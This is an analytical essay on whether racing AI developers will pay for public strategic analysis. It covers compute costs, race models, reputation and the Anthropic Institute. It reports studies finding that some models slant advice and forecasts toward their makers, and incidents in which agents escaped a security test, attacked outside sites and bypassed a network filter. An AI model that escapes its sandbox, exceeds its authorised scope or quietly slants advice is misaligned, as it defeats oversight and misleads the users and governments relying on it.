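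OpenAI disbanded the AGI Readiness team he led, Fortune (2024) reported. Its economists moved under Chatterji, and the company divided the remaining staff among other teams. Some projects went to a new Mission Alignment team. Closing the team didn't end all its work, and the economic research apparently grew. Determining whether OpenAI cut back on analysis for the public would require comparing budgets, projects and publications from before and after the change.

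Fortune also recalled that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had criticised Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing an AI safety paper that implicitly criticised the company. All these episodes involve one developer, and people who leave over a dispute attract more coverage than people who publish without difficulty. The episodes also provide little evidence about racing, because Brundage blamed OpenAI's prominence and the number of people reviewing its work, and a company with no rivals could have the same problem.

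### Bias in the model's advice

A government that asks an AI model for advice may get a distorted answer even if the developer withholds no reports. Some writers argue that developers have reason to train away any concerns their models express about AI development. For example, a capable model might conclude that automated AI research was advancing faster than people could oversee it and that governments should slow it down. The developer might not want the model to give regulators that advice.

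Developers could produce the bias without telling anyone to lie. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. If the rating instructions describe warnings about AI as alarmist, the trained model will give fewer of them. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) makes a related argument that developers consider possible scrutiny and regulation when they set a model's stance on contested political topics, and that the same contentious answer is riskier for the developer when hundreds of millions of people use the system.

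*Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tests the narrower question of whether models go easy on the companies that made them. Finke and Casper asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 kinds of prompt. AI judges, which weren't told which company had made each model, scored how favourable the answers were. Finke and Casper, who had registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, then compared how each company's models treated their own maker with how they treated other companies, allowing for some stories being worse than others.

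On the study's measure of bias, a model that was always entirely favourable to its maker and entirely unfavourable to everyone else would score 1, and an even-handed model would score 0. Models from xAI, the developer of Grok, scored 0.15. The Chinese developer DeepSeek's models scored 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Alibaba's, Meta's and Google's models scored close to zero, and the study found no evidence of bias in them. A score of 0.15 is larger than it looks, because a model that scored near 1 would be too obviously biased to use.

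Such a bias could affect policy. Finke and Casper gave DeepSeek V4 Pro an article about OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek had improperly harvested its data, and asked whether this was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more. The model answered no, calling the allegation an unsubstantiated claim by a direct competitor. The researchers chose this example because it was unusually favourable, so it isn't typical of the model's answers.

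The results don't show what caused the bias. A developer might have deliberately trained the model to protect the company's reputation, or introduced the bias by accident, for instance by including employees' favourable writing in the training data. The bias might also have developed without anything in the training aiming at it. At all four companies whose models had a measurable bias, the newest and most capable model was the least biased. That could be real progress or coincidence, or newer models may be better at recognising a test.

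Forecasts can shift in the same way. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts in which a user mentioned a possible investment in a named AI company, then asked for the chance that the AI bubble would burst within five years. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was a competitor. OpenAI's GPT models showed no such difference, and Google's Gemini was slightly less favourable when the user named Google. Some models may have treated this as a question about the named company's prospects, so a second test asked for the chance that any company would reach AGI with language models, and named a company only in passing. Two Claude models still gave answers that favoured Anthropic.

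Another test from the same study is closer to a policy analyst's work. A user choosing between two jobs asked for research on how much interesting work matters. A paper on how employees reshape dull jobs tends to support taking the less interesting job. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of its answers when Anthropic was offering that job, but in only 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. A model could slant a policy brief in the same way while citing only real papers, and a minister's staff would find the slant hard to notice. Fable 5 did mention a possible conflict of interest in more than half of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic. Most of the other models mentioned possible bias in fewer than 1% of theirs.

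Betley and colleagues warn against using these results to rank developers, because they designed the tests mainly by trying them on Claude, and many of the biases were small. They also found a partial remedy. When coding agents graded answers labelled with the names of the models that had supposedly written them, telling the agents to load only the questions and answers removed the bias. A ministry could hide company names in some of its questions, but it could hardly do so when asking for advice about a particular developer's next release.

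*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models preferred the company linked to whichever identity the researchers assigned them, even when both the model and the company were fictional. Part of a model's bias towards its developer may therefore come from being told who made it, which would be easier to undo than a bias built in by training.

These tests compare a model's treatment of its own maker with its treatment of other companies, so they can't show whether developers have trained away concerns about AI development in general. If every developer had trained its models to play down the dangers of AI, the models would be equally lenient toward all the companies, and the tests would show no bias. A better test would ask a model the same policy questions before and after its developer trained it to be an assistant, and check both sets of answers against independent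 experts.

### When a developer wants regulators to know

New rules can hurt a developer's rivals more than they hurt the developer. Suppose the developer in the worked example already has the security systems that a new rule would require. The rule now costs it 1% of the benefit of its analysis instead of 7%, and the setback to its rivals is worth 5% to it. Its captured share is then 10% − 4% − 1% + 5% = 10%, so it spends $1 million, just as it did before the example included rivals and regulators. In a race, a rule that delays the developer by a week and its rival by a month gives the developer a three-week gain on its rival.

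This possibility has made people suspicious of developers that warn governments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly said that AI could automate a large amount of white-collar work. David Sacks, the White House's special adviser on AI, accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", eWeek reported. Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Sacks's accusation doesn't establish Anthropic's motive, and a warning can be sincere and accurate and still help the company that gives it. Amodei's statements do show that racing developers don't always keep quiet about job losses.

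A developer's analysis is less useful when readers distrust the developer's motives. Brundage noted that people often dismiss industry claims about rapid AI progress as hype, and he hoped to argue for urgency more credibly as an independent researcher. If a ministry ignores a sound forecast because the developer would profit from a law based on it, society gains little from the forecast.

A developer that wants regulation also has reason to be selective about what it studies. One with strong security might pay for a study of how spies could steal AI models, because a security law would burden its rivals more. It would have much less reason to study a tax on compute that would cost every large developer about the same. Competition can produce some of the missing analysis, since a developer may gladly publish evidence that a rival's model is unsafe. But its rivals have no similar reason to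 publish the case for the tax, because they would also have to pay it.

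## What does compute spent on analysis cost a developer in a race?

Even an analysis that wouldn't help rivals or worry regulators uses chips that the developer could be using to improve its next model. If the developer can easily rent more chips, the analysis costs only the extra rent. If it can't, the analysis slows work on the model, which might let a rival finish first.

### The price of an hour on a chip

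In late November 2026 SpaceX, which rents out chips from its data centres, was asking $10 to $12 an hour for each Nvidia Blackwell chip in small clusters, down from $15 or more. Large customers such as Anthropic and Google already paid about the lower price, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter post that draws on press reports and market research. SpaceX was offering an older Nvidia chip, the H200, for about $5 an hour.

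Rents for AI chips had risen for much of the year before they slipped. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors in November that customers renewing multi-year rentals of older chips had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, which relays that reporting, says some multi-year rents fell 30–40% within a few weeks. At one event for trading compute contracts, 59% of the participants were selling and 23% were buying. However, three index providers cited in World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* say rents had stayed fairly stable, though their data come mostly from specialist rental companies, and the giant cloud providers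 account for most demand.

The rent on a chip is a poor guide to what it is worth to a developer that can't find one. The H100 rent index in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* stayed at about $2.80 an hour from January to March 2026, but from February the same page listed the H100 as sold out for on-demand rental. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributed this to a surge in demand, driven by soaring use of Claude and of open models and by AI companies spending newly raised money. A developer that urgently needed a thousand more chips might have paid far more than $2.80 an hour for each. Economists call the most a company would pay for one more unit of something scarce its shadow price.

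When chips are plentiful, the shadow price of compute falls back towards the rent. World Journal reports that some AI companies regret renting so much compute and have begun to resell it. An hour of compute spent on a forecast costs these companies roughly what another company would have paid for it. Anthropic has decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, according to Parekh. That suggests it valued them at less than their rent, although it may have wanted newer chips. Running a thousand agents for a month might cost $16 million. At $5 an hour, a developer could rent about 4,400 H200s for thirty days with that money, which is less than a tenth of the number in Anthropic's lease.

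A developer could also use its chips to serve customers. AI services charge by the token, a small unit of text. In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, Phillips (2026) reports that token prices fell in 2026 while chip rents rose, and attributes the fall to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. An hour of chip time may not earn less, because better software can produce more tokens in that hour. But Phillips also reports that growth in AI spending has slowed sharply, especially among the heaviest users. A developer with idle chips and no customers for them gives up little revenue by running an analysis.

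### How many days would it lose?

To estimate the delay, assume that the speed of progress is proportional to compute raised to a power a. If a = 1, doubling the number of chips doubles the speed. If a = 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times as many chips.

Suppose a model would take T days to develop with all the developer's chips. If the developer diverts a share s of them to analysis for the whole project, the rest work at (1−s)ᵃ times the original speed, and the project takes T(1−s)⁻ᵃ days. The delay is therefore

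T((1−s)⁻ᵃ − 1).

For a one-year project with a = 0.5, diverting 1% of the chips adds about 1.8 days, 10% adds about 20 and 20% adds about 43. When s is small, the delay is close to a × s × T, so halving either the share diverted or the length of time roughly halves the delay. A developer that diverts 10% for one year and then takes the chips back loses slightly less, about 19 days, because it does the remaining work at full speed.

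| Share of chips diverted for a one-year project | a = 0.25 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.65 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9 days | 1.8 days | 2.4 days | 3.7 days |
| 10% | 10 days | 20 days | 26 days | 41 days |
| 20% | 21 days | 43 days | 57 days | 91 days |

Developers' spending on compute gives a rough estimate of a, the exponent on compute. In the simplest economic model of production, a company that minimizes its costs spends on each input in proportion to that input's exponent. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman et al., 2024) estimated that hardware accounted for 47–65% of the cost of developing several leading models, and research staff for 29–49%. If doubling both chips and staff would double the speed of progress, a would be about 0.5 to 0.65. It would be lower if larger teams duplicated work.

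This calculation assumes that a developer can replace some chips with people, which is uncertain. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted two models to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Compute and researchers could substitute for each other in the first model, while in the second, adding one helped little without adding the other. If the second model is right and chips are the bottleneck, a is close to 1, and the delays are about twice as long as with a = 0.5.

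Automated AI research should also raise *a*, because developers would then use chips for research labour as well as for experiments. The developers with the best AI analysts would therefore lose the most time by lending them to a labour ministry.

A small amount of analysis still causes little delay. If a developer uses 200,000 chips to build its next model, the chips would cost about $19 billion a year at $11 per GPU-hour. A thousand agents costing $16 million would take about 1% of that compute for a month. This would delay the model by about three and a half hours if a = 0.5, and by about seven if a = 1.

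### What is a day worth?

The cost of a delay depends on how close the race is. Suppose two developers expect to finish on the same day, but the gap between their actual finishing dates follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 90 days. Each has a 50% chance of winning. If one of them diverts 1% of its chips for a year and so falls 1.8 days behind, its chance drops by about 0.8 percentage points. If coming first is worth $10 billion, as in the earlier example, its expected loss is about $80 million.

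A developer that expects to finish L days ahead wins with probability Φ(L/90), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a 180-day lead, that probability is 97.7%, and the same 1.8-day delay would lower it by about 0.1 percentage points, a loss worth $11 million. A developer 180 days behind would also see its chance of winning fall by only about 0.1 points, because it would probably have lost anyway. Diverting 10% of the chips lowers the probability of winning by about 9 points in an even race but only 1.5 with the 180-day lead.

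One per cent of 200,000 chips for a year is about 17.5 million GPU-hours, so a loss of $80 million makes each GPU-hour worth a little under $5 in the race. That is less than the $11 rent, so the developer would do better to rent the chips out, unless progress on the model also had other benefits. If the prize were $100 billion, each hour would be worth about $47. An hour's value in the race equals the rent when the prize is about $24 billion in an even race, or about $170 billion for a developer with a 180-day lead.

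With the $100 billion prize, the developer would want to rent many more chips, but if it can rent them at $11 an hour, it can also rent some for the analysis without taking any from its model-builders. The race raises the cost of analysis above the market rent only when the developer can't get enough extra chips in time. The race premise is therefore weaker in a surplus, such as some sellers reported in November 2026, and stronger in a shortage like the one that spring. Even in a surplus, the developer may not want to load its best unreleased model onto another company's computers, and then the analysis has to compete for chips that the developer controls.

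The effect can be large when chips are short. At $47 an hour, compute for analysis costs the developer more than four times the market rent. In the earlier worked example, a developer that captured 10% of the benefit spent $1 million on analysis. At that price, it would spend only about $56,000.

Most of this extra cost to the developer is a gain to its rival rather than a loss to society. When one developer's chance of winning falls by 0.8 percentage points, its rival's rises by the same amount, so an expected $80 million moves from one company to the other. The public waits longer only if the delayed developer would have come first, so the capability arrives about 0.9 days later on average. If the two companies seemed equally safe, a government would care much less than their shareholders about who won, though it might have more reason to care if it thought the rival was more careless.

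### If both developers gave up the same share

The expected loss in the race disappears if both developers divert 1% of their chips. Each finishes about 1.8 days later, and each still has a 50% chance of winning. If one developer is ahead, diverting the same percentage slightly helps the leader. For example, if the leader has a year of work left and the other developer has a year and a half, the leader is delayed by about 1.8 days and the other by about 2.8, so the gap widens by nearly a day.

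A developer might not divert the chips if the other doesn't. Suppose a study by either developer is worth $50 million to each of them, and being the only one to divert chips costs a developer $80 million in the race. The table shows one developer's gain in millions of dollars, excluding the revenue both would lose by selling their models 1.8 days later.

| | Rival diverts 1% | Rival diverts nothing |
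|---|---|---|
| **Developer diverts 1%** | 100 | −30 |
| **Developer diverts nothing** | 130 | 0 |

The developer gains $30 million more by using its chips for the model than for the study, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so neither does the study, even though both would gain $100 million if both took part. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

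As with the five developers earlier, each company would gain by breaking an agreement. Cheating could be hard to detect, because an agent forecasting AI progress for the public and an agent planning the company's next training run may do similar work. Requiring each company to publish a certain number of studies would be easier, but companies could meet the requirement with bland studies that take little compute. A third developer outside the agreement would bring back some of the original loss. Competitors that agree to slow their products may also violate antitrust law, although agreeing to fund public studies sounds less like a cartel.

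### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how a race could make AI developers neglect safety. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for weak capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

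A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. If μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth se to it. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk ε of destroying its own prize. The two effects balance when se/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses

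s = μ/(en),

or full safety if that expression exceeds 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety.

Knowledge of capabilities makes this worse. If all capabilities are public, the team in second place knows exactly how much safety it must give up to win. If it trails by Δ, it can overtake only by accepting a chance of success just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). Overtaking is no longer worth it once s falls to Δ/e, so the leader lowers its safety to that point. When the second team is close behind, the leader therefore takes very few precautions.

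Armstrong and colleagues also solved the case in which each team knows only its own capability. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ = 2 and e = 1.

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

The numbers depend on arbitrary units and aren't estimates of real risk. Halving the enmity cuts the figure for two fully informed teams from 42% to 23%. The two patterns also don't always hold. At low values of μ and e, teams that know only their own capability can be more dangerous than fully informed ones. At high values of μ, adding more teams reduces the danger when each knows only its own capability, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team taking large risks.

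The model is about safety, and some of its results change if we replace safety with public analysis. A team that puts less effort into analysis still raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. But it no longer puts its own prize at risk, so it loses only the share of the analysis's benefit that it would have captured. A winner that never studied how its product affects clerical jobs could still collect the whole prize, whereas a winner that took no precautions in the original model would certainly cause a disaster. Public analysis should therefore be easier to drop than safety, unless it might reveal a danger to the developer itself.

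The number of teams also matters for a different reason than in the original model, where each extra team makes it less likely that a careless team will win and suffer the consequences. A team that neglects analysis loses its share of the benefit whether or not it wins, so that effect disappears. Extra teams can still reduce each other's contributions if, as described earlier, one relies on another's study. But losing teams' studies remain useful, whereas only the winner's precautions matter in the original model. A government might get its best forecasts from a developer that is too far behind for a day's delay to matter much, if that developer's models are good enough.

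If developers knew more about their rivals' progress, the amount of analysis they provided would vary more. A developer that knew it was six months ahead could lend agents to a ministry, while one that discovered a rival was a week behind would want every chip back. Some public analysis would itself reveal how close the developers are, such as a careful forecast of when each will automate its research. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, that knowledge can increase the danger. They suggest that keeping capabilities secret might sometimes help, but warn that secrecy makes it harder for teams to build the trust they need for an agreement.

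### Does hurrying pay?

In all these calculations, winning is worth something. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, doubts that this is clear. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) argues that the fact that many companies are hurrying to build AI doesn't show that hurrying is in any company's interest. She compares the developers to champions who play chess aggressively at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They behave as if they were in a chess tournament, but they are mistaken about how to win.

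The title refers to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do. Each horse may hold treasure or enemy soldiers, and seeing another city pull one in isn't a good enough reason to want the biggest. Grace is especially concerned about people using the race story to excuse placing heavy burdens on other people and to give up on persuading rivals to slow down. Both uses require that the incentives form a race, which the fact that people are racing doesn't establish.

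Her objection applies to the $10 billion prize. Suppose the first developer to reach some capability has an 80% chance of gaining $15 billion and a 20% chance of losing $60 billion in a disaster that harms only that developer. The expected prize is then zero, so losing 0.8 percentage points of the chance of winning costs a developer nothing. This changes if the disaster would ruin every developer equally, whoever caused it. A developer then can't escape the risk by letting its rival go first, so it may still prefer to win, although both would prefer to proceed more carefully together.

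A company that believes it is in a race will hoard its chips even if it is wrong, so the race premise still holds as a prediction of how developers behave. It is a much weaker justification for neglecting public analysis, because a developer may need good strategic analysis to learn whether it is in a race at all. If it is wrong about the race, it has undervalued that analysis for its own purposes too.

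### What have developers slowed down for?

In July 2023, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever announced a new OpenAI team in *Introducing Superalignment*. The team was to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and OpenAI made it an unusually large pledge of 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, over four years. Taking 20% of a developer's chips for a year would delay its models by about 43 days if a = 0.5. The actual delay would have been shorter, because the pledge didn't cover chips that OpenAI acquired later. If its total compute grew fourfold, 20% of the original stock would be 5% of the new total, and the delay would be about nine and a half days a year.

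About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune that OpenAI never delivered the promised compute and that its leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, 2024). Leike resigned in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, 2024). OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups.

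This is what we would expect under the race premise, but internal politics could also explain it. Sutskever had been on the losing side when OpenAI's board briefly fired Sam Altman in November 2023, and Goldman and Kahn note that he seemed to disappear after Altman's return. A team whose leader had lost his influence might have struggled to get chips even if OpenAI had no competitors. Still, a developer gains more from research on controlling its own future models than from a study of regional unemployment. If a public promise didn't secure compute for that research, an unannounced good intention is unlikely to secure it for such a study.

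In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This condition fits the example above, in which a short delay harms a developer with a 180-day lead only about a seventh as much as it harms one in an even race. But a promise that depends on having a lead protects the public least when the race is closest.

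Even so, developers accepted delays later that year. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then imposed a two-week pause on reinforcement learning for models it planned to release, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic had also disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during faulty tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

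A two-week halt to all work on a model would delay a developer about as much as diverting 7% of its chips for a year, again with a = 0.5. In the even race above, it would reduce the developer's chance of winning by about six percentage points. OpenAI paused only part of its training, so its loss was probably smaller, but it could still have been much larger than the loss from running a thousand agents for a month. Racing developers could therefore probably accept losing a few hours' progress to public analysis.

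In September OpenAI went further and announced that it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models, after an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI also shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

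All these delays followed failures by the developers' own systems. Such failures threaten the public, but they can also bring lawsuits, lost customers and investigations, so a company has private reasons to stop and fix them. A developer that fails to tell a labour ministry about coming job losses faces no similar consequences. The pauses therefore show that developers will give up time to deal with their own accidents, but they are little evidence that developers would do the same for a purely public benefit. A pause also doesn't necessarily free up chips for public analysis. OpenAI's September pause covered its best models' use of tools, and an AI analyst would need those tools to search for data or run calculations.

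Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, argued that developers should slow down together. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other developers. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

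Anthropic acted alone on the proposal that would probably delay it least, but called for coordination on the pace of development, where acting alone could make it lose the race. We would expect this both from a company that sincerely wanted to slow down but feared its rivals and from one that wanted credit for a slowdown it didn't expect to happen. Contributing compute to public analysis would be a cheaper way to test a developer's sincerity. A developer could promise a ministry 1% of its compute during the next chip shortage and let an outside auditor check that the ministry received it. In an even race with a $10 billion prize, keeping that promise for a year would cost the developer about $80 million, but it wouldn't hurt the developer's position in the race if its rivals made and kept the same promise.

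## Does reputation make the work worth paying for?

A developer that lends a ministry 1% of its chips for a study can also publicize the loan, which may bring in money from people who never pay for the study itself. A researcher with several job offers may choose the company she trusts to be honest about its products. A bank may prefer a supplier that admits what its models get wrong. Investors may expect fewer scandals from such a company, and a minister may consult it before drafting a law.

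These returns could be large because they affect the developer's whole business. Suppose a reputation for candour attracts ten researchers who would otherwise have joined a rival, and each is worth $3 million a year more to the developer than they cost. That $30 million a year could pay for a sizeable research group. In a race, the developer also benefits because its rival doesn't get those researchers. Anthropic evidently sees reputation as a business asset. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when the company filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it listed the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the risks to investors.

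In the earlier worked example, four of the developer's ten percentage points of captured benefit came from goodwill and sales. If reputation were worth much more, so that goodwill and sales contributed 14 points, the captured share would double to 20% and spending would quadruple to $4 million, which is still only 4% of the $100 million optimum. The developer would spend half the optimum only if the captured share reached about 71%, with 65 points coming from reputation. If returns to analysis diminish more slowly (a = 3/4 in the earlier table), doubling the share from 10% to 20% multiplies spending by sixteen, but only from $10,000 to $160,000.

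Reputation makes more difference when publishing hurts the developer. If goodwill added ten percentage points, the developer's captured share in the earlier example would rise from −1% to 9%. The developer would then spend $810,000 of its own money and would accept a government's offer to fund more.

The reputational benefit of additional spending may also shrink quickly. Recruits and customers choose between companies, so a developer only has to look more open than its rivals. If a $30 million research group brings in $100 million of goodwill, the developer will want to keep it. But it will double the group's budget only if the second $30 million brings in at least another $30 million of goodwill, which is doubtful once everyone considers it the most open company. Two developers competing for that title could, however, push up each other's spending. They might even overspend on the most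 visible studies, since some of the recruits one gains would otherwise have joined the other.

### The Anthropic Institute

Anthropic set up an in-house group for this kind of work, the Anthropic Institute, on 11 March 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026). Its head is Jack Clark, a co-founder who also became the company's Head of Public Benefit. The institute combined three existing teams. The Frontier Red Team tests the limits of what Anthropic's models can do, the Societal Impacts team studies how people use AI, and the Economic Research team tracks AI's effects on jobs and the wider economy.

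At the launch, Anthropic also announced new work on forecasting AI progress and on how powerful AI will interact with the legal system. It promised to report candidly on what it was learning, using information that only developers of the most advanced models have. The first hires included Anton Korinek, an economist on leave from the University of Virginia, and Zoë Hitzig, who had studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI.

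The research agenda that Anthropic published in May has four areas:

- *Economic diffusion* covers who adopts AI, who gains from it and what happens to jobs. One question is whether AI companies and governments could slow AI's spread through particular industries, much as central banks use interest rates to restrain inflation.
- *Threats and resilience* covers AI's use in cyberattacks, biological weapons and surveillance, and includes planning for a crisis between states or companies.
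- *AI systems in the wild* covers what happens to people and institutions that rely on AI, such as whether people's critical thinking gets worse.
- *AI-driven R&D* covers AI that helps to build its successors. Anthropic asks how company leaders, boards and governments could hold a fire drill for a sudden acceleration.

Anthropic promised more frequent and detailed data on AI and work, research on where society most needs to invest in resilience, and more information about how much AI had sped up the company's own research. Much of this is strategic analysis for society as defined at the start.

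Anthropic wrote the agenda with its Long-Term Benefit Trust and expects the Institute's work to increasingly inform the trust's decisions. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed for the share sale, the trust has the formal power to elect and remove a majority of the board in general, and Anthropic intends the trustees to have no financial stake in the company. Such trustees would find an accurate report useful even if it did nothing for the company's image. But a private report to them would not help a labour ministry unless Anthropic also published it or changed its behaviour in response.

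Anthropic has since published work that matches its promises, although some of it may have come from outside the Institute. *When AI builds itself*, the June publication with the three scenarios described earlier, covered the speed-up in Anthropic's own research. According to Campbell, in September the company proposed measures of the pace of AI development, including how much compute goes to AI R&D, and thought other developers could report them too. Anthropic has also used its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, to study Canada.

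### Thirty people in a company of thousands

The Institute began with about 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had about 5,300 employees and had earned $35 billion in revenue over the previous twelve months, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Thirty people would be about 0.6% of that workforce. The share was probably higher in March, when the company was smaller, and the Institute was also hiring.

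If each of the 30 cost $1 million a year, including compute, the Institute would cost $30 million a year. The $1 million is a guess, but even if it is several times too low, the total is small for Anthropic. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, so $30 million would have covered about fifteen hours of that spending. To bring in $30 million, reputation would need to add less than 0.1% to the company's yearly revenue. So the Institute plausibly pays for itself, but its existence is only weak evidence that Anthropic would fund one ten times as large.

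Much of the work would also have happened without an Institute, since the three teams already existed. They don't spend all their time on public questions either. For example, the Frontier Red Team used Claude to search the code of the Firefox web browser for security flaws, then tested whether Claude could work out how to exploit them. This helps Firefox's users, but Anthropic also learns what its own model can do.

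Anthropic said in its share filing that it had committed a larger sum, $200 million, to work with governments on studying how AI changes economies and society, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). That would pay for the imagined Institute for more than six years at $30 million a year, or for about four days of the company's computing. If most of the money goes to analysis that governments can use, the commitment is better evidence against the revenue premise than the Institute is.

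### What other developers publish

OpenAI's closest equivalent is its economic research team, which had about a dozen people in August 2026 and was at the centre of the dispute over unwelcome findings. In November OpenAI also published data on how much its models had improved at predicting text during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, it asked other developers to do the same and proposed the measure as a way to track the pace of AI progress. An outside forecaster could use such data even if OpenAI made no forecasts itself.

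Google DeepMind was advertising for a Chief AGI Economist in January 2026, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #153*. Its researchers had already led *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a book-length study of how widespread AI assistants might affect society. Meta has backed Open Loop, a programme that tests proposed AI rules with companies and reports the results to policymakers. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) explains how the company would handle dangers from its own models, which is useful to a regulator, but it doesn't compare policies or forecast economic effects.

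Developers seem to compete for the people who do this work, as Hitzig's move from OpenAI to Anthropic suggests. That competition could raise spending on the work, or just raise salaries if only a few economists know enough about AI to do it.

### Which work earns a reputation?

A developer earns reputation for the work its audience sees. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, explains why strong rewards for the tasks an employer can measure draw effort away from the tasks it can't. The same problem arises at an institute with 30 staff, where two economists who write a monthly jobs bulletin have less time to answer a labour ministry's questions in private. If reputation became more valuable, the institute could therefore end up giving less private advice.

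Suppose five of the 14 points of goodwill and sales come from recruits, four from customers, three from investors and two from government officials. A warning about a flaw in power-grid software has to stay confidential at least until engineers fix the flaw. If it stays confidential permanently, only the officials know which developer produced it. The developer then gets two points from the officials and six from using the findings itself, so its captured share is 8% and it spends $640,000 on such work. It would spend $4 million on published work equally valuable to society. The gap narrows if the developer can take credit after the repair.

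Reputation also does less to reward slow work. Anthropic has promised monthly reports on how AI is changing work, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, and each one is a chance to get press coverage. The agenda also includes the question of how professions will produce experts if AI takes over the junior jobs in which people used to learn. A good answer might need ten years of data on the careers of paralegals and junior programmers. By then the researchers might have left, and the result would come too late to influence anyone choosing an employer this year.

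Axios called the Institute's agenda partly "a positioning play" that extended Anthropic's brand as the responsible developer. Clark replied that the aim had always been to "tell the whole story", including risks and benefits. Both accounts could be true, since a study of how AI might double the number of new medicines would help the public and also please almost everyone whose opinion matters to the company.

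Other subjects please one audience and put off another. A safety-minded recruit may admire a company that says its products could cause a catastrophe, while an investor may want to hear that the company has the problem under control. Anthropic warned in its share filing that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning appeared among 88 risk factors covering 93 pages, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Mowshowitz nevertheless thought the company had played down the danger and tried to sound as normal as possible. The warning is weak evidence of what reputation can achieve, because US law requires companies selling shares to describe the main risks, and a company that leaves one out may be sued.

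Political goodwill depends on who is in office. Officials who dislike warnings about AI may think worse of a developer for publishing them. The Decoder reported that Anthropic launched the Institute while suing 17 federal agencies over the government's decision to classify it as a supply chain risk. Anthropic also expanded its lobbying and policy staff at the same time.

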